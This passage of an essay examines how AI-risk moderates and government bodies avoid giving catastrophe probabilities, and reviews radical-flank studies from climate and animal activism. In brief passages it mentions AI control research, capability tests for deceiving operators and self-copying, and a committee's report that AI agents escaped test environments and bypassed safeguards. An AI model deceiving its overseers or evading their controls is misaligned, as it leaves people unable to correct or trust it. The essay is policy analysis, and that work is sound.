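When Amodei disowns doomers, his audience learns of a disagreement. Policy researchers and government officials tend to distance themselves more quietly. They give no probability of catastrophe, describe what tests have found and what nobody knows yet, and make limited requests. This gives audiences less to be shocked by, but they can't tell whether the speaker puts the chance of disaster at 1% or 50%.

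An omission is harder to interpret than a disavowal. A researcher might leave out a p(doom) to avoid sounding like Yudkowsky, because the figure seems too uncertain to be useful, or because the paper is about something else. An official might not have the authority to publish one.

### Cheap changes inside companies

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies "AI control", or ways to stop an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is trying to. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), he sorts people who worry about AI by what they ask for. "Radicals" want costly restrictions on AI development. He gives PauseAI's campaigners and Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, as examples. "Moderates" look for precautions that a company could afford on a small safety budget, and try to persuade it to raise that budget a little.

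Moderates in this sense needn't have moderate beliefs. Shlegeris says he doesn't necessarily disagree with radicals and is excited about many of their projects. He describes AI companies as full of intelligent and often well-meaning people, but also as "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world" through ignorance, greed and personal ambition. Amodei has said nothing so harsh about his own industry. An investor who read Shlegeris's description would probably call him a doomer, yet his requests are among the smallest anyone makes.

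Shlegeris argues that moderates get better feedback than radicals do. A moderate spends the day trying to persuade company staff who know the technology well. They notice if he bluffs and think less of him, and they attack any weak step in his argument, so he has to repair it or drop it. He also makes specific requests and can see whether anyone carries them out. A radical has to win over legislators and the public, who know less about AI and have little time for it, so he needs to be striking and sound confident. A sloppy argument may survive for years because nobody in that audience can tell it is sloppy. Shlegeris thinks the effect is large, and people who work on radical policy often seem to him disconnected from reality.

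He says this advantage isn't a strong reason to think that moderates have the better strategy, and that working inside an AI company, which he doesn't do, poses serious risks to a person's judgment. He also warned that his categories might mislead, and later said he had written the post in about 20 minutes. The post doesn't compare the two groups' forecasting records, so his evidence is mostly his own experience.

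When a reader asked for concrete successes, Shlegeris named the companies' research on AI control and their partial plans to adopt it, including Google DeepMind's. Another reader doubted that he had made much difference, because the basic idea was obvious and companies would probably have come to it anyway. Shlegeris replied that working out the details had changed what they planned to do. Both could be right, since companies often neglect obvious precautions until someone works out the details.

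### Yudkowsky's reply and two old forecasts

Yudkowsky answered that moderates are selected for agreeable views. He argued that people who reach moderate-sounding conclusions stay comfortable with one another, while anyone who follows the evidence eventually reaches an awkward conclusion and the others call that person an extremist. He doesn't think extremists are always right. He accused the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy of enjoying being extreme for its own sake, and another reader asked Yudkowsky for proof.

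He offered as evidence two forecasts from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the research on AI safety. Ajeya Cotra's "bio anchors" report estimated how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI by comparing it with biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs. Its median date for transformative AI was around 2050. In 2021, Joseph Carlsmith estimated a 5% risk of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Yudkowsky said this estimate included only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build "agentic AI", meaning systems that make plans and act on them.

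He got some facts wrong and accepted the corrections. Cotra's report came out in 2020, not 2021. Carlsmith's 80% was the chance of strong incentives to build a narrower class of systems, which would outperform the best humans at some powerful tasks, plan towards objectives, and understand how power over people works.

The 80% also matters less than Yudkowsky implied. Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it:

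- 65% that building such systems becomes feasible
- 80% that there are strong incentives to build them
- 40% that aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive
- 65% that some misaligned ones seek power in damaging ways
- 40% that this grows into the permanent disempowerment of humanity
- 95% that such an outcome counts as an existential catastrophe

The product is 5.1%. Raising the second figure from 80% to 100% lifts it only to 6.4%.

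Yudkowsky's broader complaint still holds after the correction. He calls it the "multiple stage fallacy" when a forecaster divides an event into many steps, gives each a middling probability, and gets a small number at the end. Six steps at 60% each give less than 5%, while six at 90% give 53%. A cautious forecaster who prefers middling answers will therefore get a low total without deciding that the risk is low. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

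The evidence on bio anchors is mixed. At the end of 2026, its median of 2050 looks much too late, but Cotra's forecast covered a wide range of dates and, as one reader pointed out, gave about a 25% chance by 2040. Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that his own behavior revealed "a distribution whose median seems to fall well before 2050", and the reader took that median to be 2040 for the sake of argument. On that reading, Cotra put the chance by 2040 at about 25% and Yudkowsky put it at 50%, so Yudkowsky was closer, but by less than his scorn suggested.

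A critic can't show that moderates are wrong more often by picking two of their bad forecasts. Other readers countered with the expectation that AI would go from being nearly useless at intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. A fair test would need a list of forecasts from both groups that neither group had chosen.

Shlegeris replied that his argument concerned people who press companies for specific changes to their safety practices. Hardly anyone was doing that in 2020, so Cotra and Carlsmith weren't moderates in his sense. Another reader distinguished moderate beliefs, which Yudkowsky attacked, from the moderate strategies Shlegeris had defended.

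That answers the examples but not the worry about selection, because company staff are also a group with comfortable opinions. One reader said that moderates get their feedback from reality "as interpreted by people at AI companies", and so may absorb the staff's assumptions along with their corrections. Another said that the root of regulatory capture is that people find it hard to think badly of those they spend time with. Shlegeris conceded at the start that moderates can become too friendly to companies.

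I find a different objection more serious.

One reader pointed out that nearly all the benefits on Shlegeris's list would also come from working as a physicist, and nobody would take that as a reason to think physicists understand AI risk. People get good feedback when they choose questions that allow it. Shlegeris can find out fairly soon whether a company will adopt a monitoring technique, but not whether such techniques will hold against systems far more capable than today's. He and MIRI most need to be right about the second question.

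Several readers objected to the word "radical" because it implies that the people it describes have overestimated the danger. If everyone agreed that AI was about to kill them, few would call stopping it radical. These readers suggested "marginalists", "reformers" and "revolutionaries" instead. Shlegeris was fairly generous to the people he called radicals, but the label can still bias the debate against them.

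In his post, he also explains unusually directly why a moderate may sound mild in public. He can say most of his "spicy" things in private to the people who need to hear them, without worrying about how strangers will read them. When a reader suggested that outsiders are freer to criticise AI companies openly, he agreed that this was a real drawback of his approach. Legislators and voters, who don't hear those conversations, may underestimate how worried he is.

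### Toner's case for progress and safeguards

Helen Toner is a policy researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in 2023. In a May 2025 talk, *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, she said she would leave out p(doom) and timelines because she considered both "not as productive". She instead discussed three technical questions: how far current methods can go, how much AI can speed up AI research, and whether future systems will still be tools.

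The third question covers much of the disagreement over p(doom). If AI remains a tool, the main worry is who uses it and for what. If companies build very autonomous systems, as they have strong commercial reasons to do, people also have to worry about what goals those systems pursue. Toner called the tool view "a very reasonable starting point" before explaining why she doubts it will last. A sceptic can follow her whole argument about the danger without having to accept or reject a number first.

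That month Toner also published *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), an essay in favor of both technological progress and safeguards. She borrows the writer Virginia Postrel's distinction between "dynamism", a world of constant invention, competition and experiment, and "stasis", a world that values stability and central control. Toner thinks critics are wrong to call AI safety advocates anti-technology, because the ones she knows are enthusiastic early adopters. But she agrees that some of the advocates' proposals favor stasis.

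Her least favourite example is a paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposes that some future invention could be a "black ball" that destroys civilisation by default, and suggests that preventing this would take constant surveillance of the whole world. She also criticises the assumption that fewer leading AI projects would be safer, attempts to keep dangerous AI in few hands, and the push in 2023 to make developers get a licence before training the largest models. She had helped run two workshops on licensing that year, and their conclusion was that it wasn't feasible, at least at that time.

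She prefers transparency, whistleblower protections, independent auditors and defensive technologies, all of which spread information or ability among many people. She values open models for the same reason, but would add some precautionary friction before the release of the most advanced ones.

Toner criticises other safety advocates' remedies without playing down the danger they describe. She still lists AI systems "taking over" among the threats, along with people using AI to seize power and humans gradually surrendering control. She anticipates the objection that dynamism doesn't help people who are dead or powerless. She answers that preventing the worst outcomes is only the first step, and that a society that prevents them by concentrating power hasn't succeeded either.

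Toner admits that she doesn't really have solutions. Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 2% may think audits and whistleblower laws are a sensible response, while someone who puts it at 50% will probably think they fall far short. Because Toner gives no probability, a reader can agree with everything she says about dynamism and still not know which level of risk her proposals are meant for.

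She does not always avoid labels. CSET's *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground or Be Swept Aside* summarises an earlier article in which she and her colleague Zachary Arnold used "AI doomers" for people who focus on existential threats and "ethicists" for those who focus on present harms. They wanted both camps to support practical controls, so they were not using the labels to exclude anyone.

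### How the British institute words the risk

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". In the foreword, the minister promised to move the discussion from "the speculative and philosophical" towards "the scientific and empirical".

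That promise sounds like distancing, though it includes no names. But the same foreword includes a quotation from the mathematician I. J. Good, who thought it "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". According to the introduction, some experts fear that humanity could lose control of advanced systems, "with potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences". Amodei complained in 2026 about warnings that sounded like science fiction, but a British minister had earlier used the phrase to defend taking such warnings seriously.

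The department wrote in its testing plans that there "may be a risk" that human overseers can no longer constrain a system. It then listed abilities testers could look for in a system, such as deceiving operators, copying itself and adapting to attempts to intervene. The AI Security Institute, as the body is now called, similarly presents its research as questions about how capable AI systems are at evading control and how reliably they behave as intended.

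This wording suits people who run tests. They can measure how often a model completes one of the steps needed to copy itself to another computer, but they can't run an experiment on extinction. A capability score is only part of a risk estimate, which also requires judging whether the model would use the ability, whether anyone would give it the opportunity, and whether people would stop it in time.

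In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" in the institute's name with "Security". techUK (2025), a trade association, reported that the change came with a stronger focus on security risks, including threats to the nation. The institute continued to work on loss of control, and its research agenda, published that May, included AI alignment and control among its three priorities. In *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, the institute still refers to "the possibility of developers losing control of highly intelligent AI systems". The new name reflects how ministers wanted to present the institute, but it is weak evidence of how worried its staff are.

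The AI Security Institute now exists to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", according to its government page. Neither that mission statement nor the founding paper's account of loss of control includes a probability.

### The American centre

In June 2025, the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The examples didn't include loss of control, which is also difficult to demonstrate. Testers can demonstrate some of the abilities it would require, but nobody can demonstrate the full danger without suffering it.

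The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained in the announcement about censorship and regulation imposed in the name of national security. He was distancing the centre from people who wanted to restrict AI companies, however likely those people thought a catastrophe was. The announcement did not name loss of control as a risk, and it gave no probabilities for the risks it named.

### The International AI Safety Report

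Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". They say some experts take seriously outcomes as severe as human extinction.

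Their key finding on probability is that "Expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly." Some experts consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe the results could be. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and how people will deploy it. They give no figure for the risk and don't report the range of experts' estimates.

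They argue instead from what they call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. They can therefore recommend attention to loss of control without calling it likely, because preparation may be worthwhile even when the odds are unknown. But a government can't use the dilemma to work out how much to spend, or when waiting has become more dangerous than acting.

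The authors also wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. They relied on evidence published before December 2025, and that finding soon became dated. In November 2026 the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AI agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. Those incidents fall well short of a permanent loss of control, but they involve some of the abilities that the authors were watching for in February.

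Other technical documents are similarly reticent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines loss of control in nearly the same words, and adds cases in which people passively give up control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) states that it does not quantify the risk or assess how likely particular scenarios are.

Leaving out numbers doesn't prevent misunderstanding. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence in words, as "weak plausibility", and explains that the rating reflects the immaturity of the tests, "not a determination that loss-of-control risk is low". A minister could easily miss that explanation and take "weak" as reassurance, just as a journalist can take a 10% estimate out of context.

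### Official limits or deliberate distance

The British institute's founding paper explains why it makes so few demands. The department wrote that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". It is not responsible for decisions to release a model and does not certify any system as safe. If its staff don't campaign for a halt, or even for compulsory audits, we can't infer their opinions from that. The Commons committee's job is to make recommendations, so it could list missing powers to stop dangerous development and to require incident reports.

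Those limits don't explain the missing probability. The paper's description of the institute's role doesn't forbid an estimate, and a body meant to reduce surprise might be expected to offer one. Governments can also ask officials for such judgments. Britain's 2023 National Risk Register gave a pandemic a 5–25% chance within five years, though it treated AI as a slower "chronic" risk and didn't score it. In the United States, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios, as *The Loss of Control Playbook* notes.

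The institute could have good scientific reasons for not giving a figure, since experts disagree widely, and it may also have a diplomatic one. It tests leading models before their release and works closely with the companies that make them, while the committee lists the lack of statutory powers to access models among the gaps in British law. An institute that depends on companies' cooperation has some reason not to alarm their investors. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder. None of this shows that anyone at the institute removed or withheld an estimate to avoid looking like a doomer.

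Bengio has given a personal estimate of catastrophic risk, so he has no general objection to such numbers, yet the report he chairs contains no estimate for loss of control. Its mandate was to synthesise research without making specific policy recommendations, and it doesn't necessarily represent his own views. Its senior advisers include both Hinton, who takes the risk of extinction seriously, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who argues that AI is a tool people can keep under control. They could hardly have agreed on one figure. The report could still have included the range of expert estimates, as it included forecasts of AI capabilities made with the Forecasting Research Institute, and it doesn't explain why it didn't.

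Toner is the only one of these figures who announced that she was leaving out p(doom) and explained why. Her reason was that the debate is unproductive, not that the number would frighten people. To know why the British and American institutes give no number, outsiders would need more revealing evidence than a mission statement, such as an early draft containing an estimate or testimony from the person who removed it.

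## Whether moderates gain from a more extreme wing

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the most alarming voices on AI had made a backlash certain, and many moderates fear that Yudkowsky's reputation will hurt their own. Some campaigners for a pause think instead that people will accept a request for audits more readily if they have just heard a demand to halt AI. Researchers have tested both ideas on other movements, mostly animal advocacy and climate activism. Their results suggest that moderates may benefit from a more extreme wing, but the gains are usually small, and the clearest ones come from a kind of radicalism that Yudkowsky and Soares don't practise.

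### How contrast is supposed to work

Suppose a woman reads about a climate group that damages oil companies' property, then about a second group that has similar goals but holds peaceful marches. The second group seems less extreme to her than it would have on its own. Most people think of themselves as reasonable, so she now feels she has more in common with the marchers, which psychologists call identifying with them. This leads her to support them more, and she may sign their petition or come to an event.

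Any of these steps can fail. She may not distinguish the two groups, in which case her dislike of the first spreads to the second. Psychologists call this assimilation, the opposite of contrast. She may see that the marchers are milder but still not identify with them. Or she may come to like them without wanting the policy they ask for.

Historical records rarely show whether a radical wing helped the moderates succeed or grew out of their success. Activists sometimes turn to sabotage, for example, because a moderate rival is getting all the attention. An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher randomly chooses who reads about the radicals.

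### Tactics and agendas

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two such experiments online, with 2,772 participants in all. In the first, 1,116 people read about two animal rights groups. The description of the first group had four versions, each combining one of two goals with one of two sets of tactics. The group wanted either to improve conditions on factory farms or to end all human use of animals for food. It either held marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, doused meat trucks with blood and entrails, and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which held peaceful demonstrations against cruelty to farm animals.

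The second experiment, with 1,656 people, was about climate change. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of them within one year. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The second group lobbied governments, sponsored petitions and demonstrated peacefully. Simpson and his colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, including the possibility that the radicals would harm the moderates.

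When the first group used radical tactics, average support for the second group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the second experiment. Participants also judged the second group's tactics less radical and identified with it more, as the contrast account predicts. Each gain in support is about 0.14 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen participant who had read about the radical tactics would support the second group more than a randomly chosen participant from the other condition about 54% of the time.

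A radical agenda had much less effect. It raised identification with the moderates in the animal rights experiment but not in the climate one, and it had no significant effect on support in either. The table gives the average support for the second group in all four conditions.

| First group's agenda and tactics | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate agenda, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
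| Radical agenda, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate agenda, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical agenda, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Simpson and colleagues conclude that moderates gain from a more extreme wing's tactics rather than its agenda. They suspect that outsiders trust a group's actions more than its stated aims, since any group can word its aims to look good.

The second row is the closest to Yudkowsky and Soares, who make a drastic demand by conventional means. In both experiments, the moderates did slightly better when the first group was of this kind than when it was wholly moderate, by 0.22 of a point and 1.8 points respectively. With samples this small, those differences could easily be chance, but a modest real effect can't be ruled out either.

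The experiments also tested a weaker contrast between agendas than between tactics. Participants rated the radical climate agenda about 26 points more radical than the moderate one, while the gap between radical and moderate tactics was about 46 points. An agenda that shocked people as much as stone-throwing might have helped the moderates more. Still, the experiments show that a demand most people consider radical doesn't reliably help moderates.

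Two features of the design probably exaggerate the contrast effect or make it harder to measure. Participants read about the groups within minutes of each other, and Simpson and his colleagues accept that this favours contrast, because people might blend their impressions after a longer gap. The experiments also compared a radical group with another moderate one. Nobody read about the second group alone, so the experiments don't quite measure what happens when an extreme wing appears where there was none.

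The gain also went to the moderate group, not to its cause. Participants who read about the blood and entrails were no more willing than the others to eat less meat, and the climate experiment found only that radical tactics did not reduce support for climate policies.

Two of the same researchers had earlier found that extreme protest can hurt the cause itself. In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments on movements ranging from animal rights to opposition to abortion. Extreme actions such as blocking highways reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and for its central aim in five. A radical wing could therefore improve a moderate group's standing while reducing support for what the group wants.

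### A weak link in the mechanism

*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) tested the same idea independently and got a less clear-cut result. In the first study, 485 people in Britain read an invented news article about two groups protesting against a university's cuts to sustainable catering. The article described both groups as peaceful, both as violent, or the larger as peaceful and the smaller as violent. Support for the larger, peaceful group was 3.36 out of 7 when the smaller group was also peaceful and 4.12 when the smaller group harassed people and injured a security guard. This gain of 0.50 standard deviations is more than three times the gain in Simpson's experiments.

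Their second study, of 455 Americans who read about a campaign against fracking, mostly showed a loss for the radicals. A violent group scored 2.70 when the other group was also violent and 1.91 when it was peaceful. The peaceful group's gain from being paired with a violent one, from 3.56 to 3.83, was not statistically significant, although participants who already sympathised with environmental causes did support it more. The article in this study mentioned that the two groups had split over tactics, and Dasch and colleagues suggest that this shared past may explain why their two studies had different results.

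The presence of a violent group did not make the peaceful group look less extreme in either study. The British participants even rated the peaceful group slightly more extreme (2.32 against 2.08), yet they identified with it more and supported it more. The later steps of the mechanism therefore occurred without the first. One explanation is that the extremity ratings had little room to fall, since a group that sends emails and holds quiet demonstrations already scores near the bottom of the scale. Another is that people recoiled from the violent group and settled on the nearest alternative, without changing their minds about how moderate it was. Simpson's data also cannot show that each step causes the next, because the researchers measured identification and support in the same people, and each may influence the other.

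Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the British study with 127 Americans and found almost no gain for the moderates (0.03 standard deviations). His sample was large enough to make an effect of 0.50 look unlikely, at least for Americans, but he could easily have missed a gain of 0.14. The 0.50 result was probably due to chance or specific to the audience tested. If an extreme wing helps moderates at all, 0.14 is a better guess at how much.

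### Real movements

In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, for a week. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after for *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to support and identify with Friends of the Earth more. This is the best evidence that the effect of contrast can last beyond a single study session and doesn't require violence. It is weaker than evidence from an experiment because people weren't randomly assigned to hear about the protest. Someone who had started following climate news for another reason might have noticed Just Stop Oil and warmed to Friends of the Earth at the same time.

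A German experiment was less encouraging for moderates, finding neither a positive nor a negative flank effect. In *Worth the Risk?* (2025), Joly, Wagner and Carstens gave 1,698 people one of three invented reports of a climate protest in Berlin, in which the protesters either stood in a park or, in two of the reports, blocked the street beside it. Blocking the street lowered approval of the protest from 8.0 to below 6 on an 11-point scale. Support for the protesters' demands hardly changed, and neither did feelings about Fridays for Future, the milder school-strike movement. However, the sample leaned left, and after months of news about road blockades, one more report may not have been enough to change anyone's opinion. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two smaller studies, in Australia and Britain, with similar results. People disliked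 activists who blockaded and defaced property, but the researchers found no sign that this harmed the wider movement.

An extreme wing may also help with one audience and hurt with another. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) studied how coverage of Last Generation, whose members glued themselves to roads, affected attitudes to Fridays for Future. They used a language model, which they checked against human readers, to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. For about a month after heavy coverage of the road blockades, articles and left-leaning readers' comments were more favourable to Fridays for Future than coverage of that group alone would have predicted, while right-leaning readers' comments were less favourable. Over longer periods the gains disappeared, and among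 left-leaning readers the effect turned negative.

Simpson and his colleagues found no difference between Republicans and Democrats, so this split may be limited to Germany, or to people who comment on news articles. A similar split in the United States would matter a good deal in Washington, where an AI bill usually needs votes from both parties.

The best-known historical case comes from Haines's study of outside donations to moderate civil rights organisations in the United States between 1957 and 1970. Donations to the moderates rose as groups with more radical programmes became prominent in the 1960s, whereas they should have fallen if militancy had tainted the whole movement. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped the moderates' fundraising more than they had hurt it. Donors who worried about militants had a good reason to fund more moderate groups.

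Dasch and colleagues cite less favourable evidence from the same decade. The political scientist Omar Wasow found that violent protests moved public discussion from civil rights to "social control" and pushed white voters towards the Republicans. So the movement's moderate organisations could gain donors while its political allies lost votes. The donors' motive is also hard to transfer to AI, because they faced a crisis of riots that they wanted to settle, and a book about superintelligence doesn't create that kind of pressure.

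Bill McKibben's campaign against fossil fuels is a closer parallel. McKibben, a writer and co-founder of the climate group 350.org, urged American universities to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman studied news coverage of the American climate debate and reported in 2019 that divestment had gained little ground, but that milder ideas once on the margins, such as a carbon tax, had received more attention and gained legitimacy. McKibben's campaign relied mainly on a bold demand and a moral argument, so it suggests that a radical agenda can shift a debate even if it has little effect in a ten-minute survey. But other changes in climate politics during those years may have contributed, and more coverage of a carbon tax doesn't necessarily mean that more voters supported it.

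A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen found evidence that radicals can both help and harm moderates. According to Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, a summary from the University of Hamburg, they thought harm more likely when the radicals are violent. That fits Wasow's results better than Simpson's or Dasch's, in which stone-throwing and assault did not harm the moderates. I suspect the results differ partly because people have less at stake when they read about an invented riot than when they live near a real one.

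### When moderates condemn the radicals

The moderates in Simpson's experiments never mentioned the radicals. Simpson and his colleagues guessed that disowning the radicals would strengthen the contrast. *They're going too far*, a preprint, reports a later preregistered Austrian experiment that tested something close to this on 1,407 adults who weren't activists. The researchers adapted Simpson's climate materials and varied whether the first group used moderate or radical tactics, and whether the second group, which was always moderate, endorsed the first group's actions or distanced itself from them. These were the average ratings of support for the second group.

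| | Second group endorses the first | Second group distances itself |
|---|---|---|
| First group uses moderate tactics | 3.84 | 3.72 |
| First group uses radical tactics | 3.96 | 4.60 |

When moderates distanced themselves from radicals, the radicals' presence raised support for the moderates by 0.88, or about half a standard deviation. When moderates endorsed the radicals, the gain was 0.12, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is strong evidence that disowning an extreme wing can help moderates. The sample was fairly large and closely matched the Austrian population on age, gender and region.

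However, no group of participants read about moderates who kept quiet. Endorsing vandalism probably reduces a group's support, so part of the gap between 3.96 and 4.60 may come from that reduction rather than from any benefit of distancing. Few AI moderates are choosing between endorsing an extreme wing and disowning it. Toner and Shlegeris could ignore Yudkowsky altogether, so they need to know S(1,1) − S(1,0), the difference between disowning an extreme wing and saying nothing about it. In Simpson's climate experiment, silent moderates gained 0.14 standard deviations from radical tactics, which is more than moderates in the Austrian experiment gained when they endorsed the vandalism and much less than they gained when they distanced themselves. This is a rough hint that disavowal adds something, but the two samples come from different countries, so the comparison could mislead.

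When the other group was as mild as the moderates (the top row of the table), distancing earned the moderates no extra support, and participants rated them as less warm for doing it (4.05 against 4.43). Distancing seems to work when the audience already thinks the other group has behaved badly. Someone who knows Yudkowsky only as the worried author of a book may think less of an executive who describes people like him as "quasi-religious".

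### From blockades to beliefs

The Austrian moderates objected to what the radicals had done. A group can condemn vandalism without conceding anything about the climate, because the case for cutting emissions doesn't depend on how activists behave. But people find Yudkowsky extreme mostly because of his forecast, which is closely related to the reason for having safeguards at all. A moderate who calls the forecast absurd has to explain why a milder version of it still justifies audits.

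Haines, in the encyclopedia entry *Radical Flank Effects*, writes that a group's radicalism depends on how legitimate outsiders consider its objectives, rhetoric and tactics. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, an early account of the work by Feinberg and his colleagues, lists inflammatory rhetoric among extreme tactics, alongside blocking traffic. Some warnings about AI might count as inflammatory rhetoric. A researcher's calm statement that extinction is 95% likely probably doesn't, since it is frightening but breaks no rule of public debate.

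Simpson's radical agendas are the closest comparison anyone has tested, and they did not reliably increase support. The match is imperfect because a p(doom) is a prediction rather than a goal, so listeners can think it mistaken as well as unpleasant.

Contrast could work differently between beliefs, because a listener who has just heard Yudkowsky may find Amodei's 25% reassuring. Assimilation could work differently too. People who dislike a road blockade may unfairly dislike climate activists who took no part in it. But a person who rejects Yudkowsky's argument that developers can't control the goals of powerful systems has good reason to doubt a moderate whose concern rests on part of the same argument. Being more polite won't remove that doubt. The moderate would have to show which part of the argument still holds, as Amodei tried to do with his weaker version of the case for misalignment.

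Animal advocates have long argued about messages of this kind. Faunalytics' *Moderate Vs. Radical Messaging In NGOs* describes a dispute between "welfarists", who call for better living conditions and lower meat consumption, and "abolitionists", who reject all use of animals. Welfarists expect people who feel judged to do more of what the campaigners oppose. Abolitionists answer that small improvements may make exploiting animals seem more acceptable.

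Simon Lermen, in *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect*, makes a similar point about AI. He accepts that radicals can make moderates look reasonable, but he thinks moderates can spoil the radicals' best opportunities. In his parable, treasure hunters are digging in a cave that is starting to collapse. A moderate recommends helmets and tells the others not to let "cave doomers" distract them. When a big rock falls, the others might have turned back, but the moderate persuades them to put on helmets and carry on.

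Lermen offers an argument but no data. Dasch's second study gives the argument some indirect support, because its violent group lost support when it appeared next to a peaceful one. If high-estimate advocates also lose support this way, moderates might gain at the expense of people who want more than audits. That would be harmful if audits aren't enough, but anyone who thinks a halt is a bad idea will see it as a benefit.

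The audiences also differ. Nearly all of these studies surveyed the public, and most respondents were reading about groups they had never heard of. Moderates in AI spend much of their time talking to officials, investors and company staff, who may have known people on both sides for years. A legislator's aide who has met both Soares and Toner can already tell them apart without a contrast.

### An experiment on AI

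Nobody seems to have published a radical flank experiment about AI, or one on any subject that compares moderates who condemn an extreme wing with moderates who ignore it. A single survey could fill both gaps fairly cheaply.

Every participant would read the same short interview with an invented policy researcher, who says that AI could cause a catastrophe, describes its benefits for medicine, and asks for outside audits and compulsory incident reports. Before the interview, one group would read an unrelated article about AI, and the rest would read about an invented advocate. Half of those would read about an advocate who calls extinction almost certain but asks for the same audits as the researcher. The other half would read about one who puts the risk at 10% and demands a worldwide halt. This would separate an extreme belief from an extreme demand, which Yudkowsky and Soares always present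 together.

The interview would then end with the researcher saying nothing about the advocate, disagreeing with the advocate's main claim and giving a reason, or calling the advocate a doomer whose thinking is quasi-religious. The researcher's own estimate would be the same in all versions. Comparing the last two endings would show whether the insult has an effect that the disagreement doesn't.

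The survey would mainly measure support for audits and incident reports. Participants would also rate how much they trusted the researcher and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. A follow-up some weeks later would show whether any contrast had lasted.

The study would have seven groups, one with no advocate and six that each pair one of the two kinds of advocate with one of the three endings. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as Simpson's 0.14 standard deviations between any two groups, it would need about 800 people in each, or 5,600 in total. That is twice as many as Simpson and his colleagues recruited for their two experiments combined, but a foundation that funds AI policy work could easily afford it.

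## When opponents call everyone a doomer

Moderates can gain from a contrast with Yudkowsky only if their audience sees moderates and high-estimate advocates as separate groups. Many defenders of the AI industry lump the two together, whatever the moderates say about themselves. Some people do this because nobody has told them there is a difference. Others know the difference but have good reasons to ignore it, and a better-worded disavowal won't change their minds.

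### How much lumping moderates can afford

An illustration with invented numbers shows what is at stake. Suppose the presence of an extreme wing raises support for moderates' safeguards by 4 points among people who see two groups, because of the contrast. Among people who see only one, the wing's bad reputation spills over and lowers support by 6 points. If L is the share of the audience that lumps, the average change in support is

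4(1 − L) − 6L = 4 − 10L

which is zero when L is 0.4. Moderates therefore break even when 40% of the audience lumps. They gain if the share is lower and lose if it is higher.

In this example, disowning the extreme wing helps only to the extent that it lowers L. If an executive's attack on doomers reduces lumping from 50% to 45%, the loss shrinks from 1 point to half a point. But if the attack also convinces some listeners that the danger is small, and he loses a point of support as a result, he ends up worse off than if he had kept quiet.

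Opponents can also change L, the rate of lumping. If their campaign raises it from 35% to 45%, the moderates' half-point gain becomes a half-point loss, and the opponents never have to argue against audits.

The 4 points are close to what Simpson and his colleagues measured for stone-throwing and vandalism in their climate experiment, so they are probably too high for a wing that writes books. Nobody seems to have measured the spillover for AI, or the share of people who lump moderates together with doomers.

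### Who lumps, and what they gain

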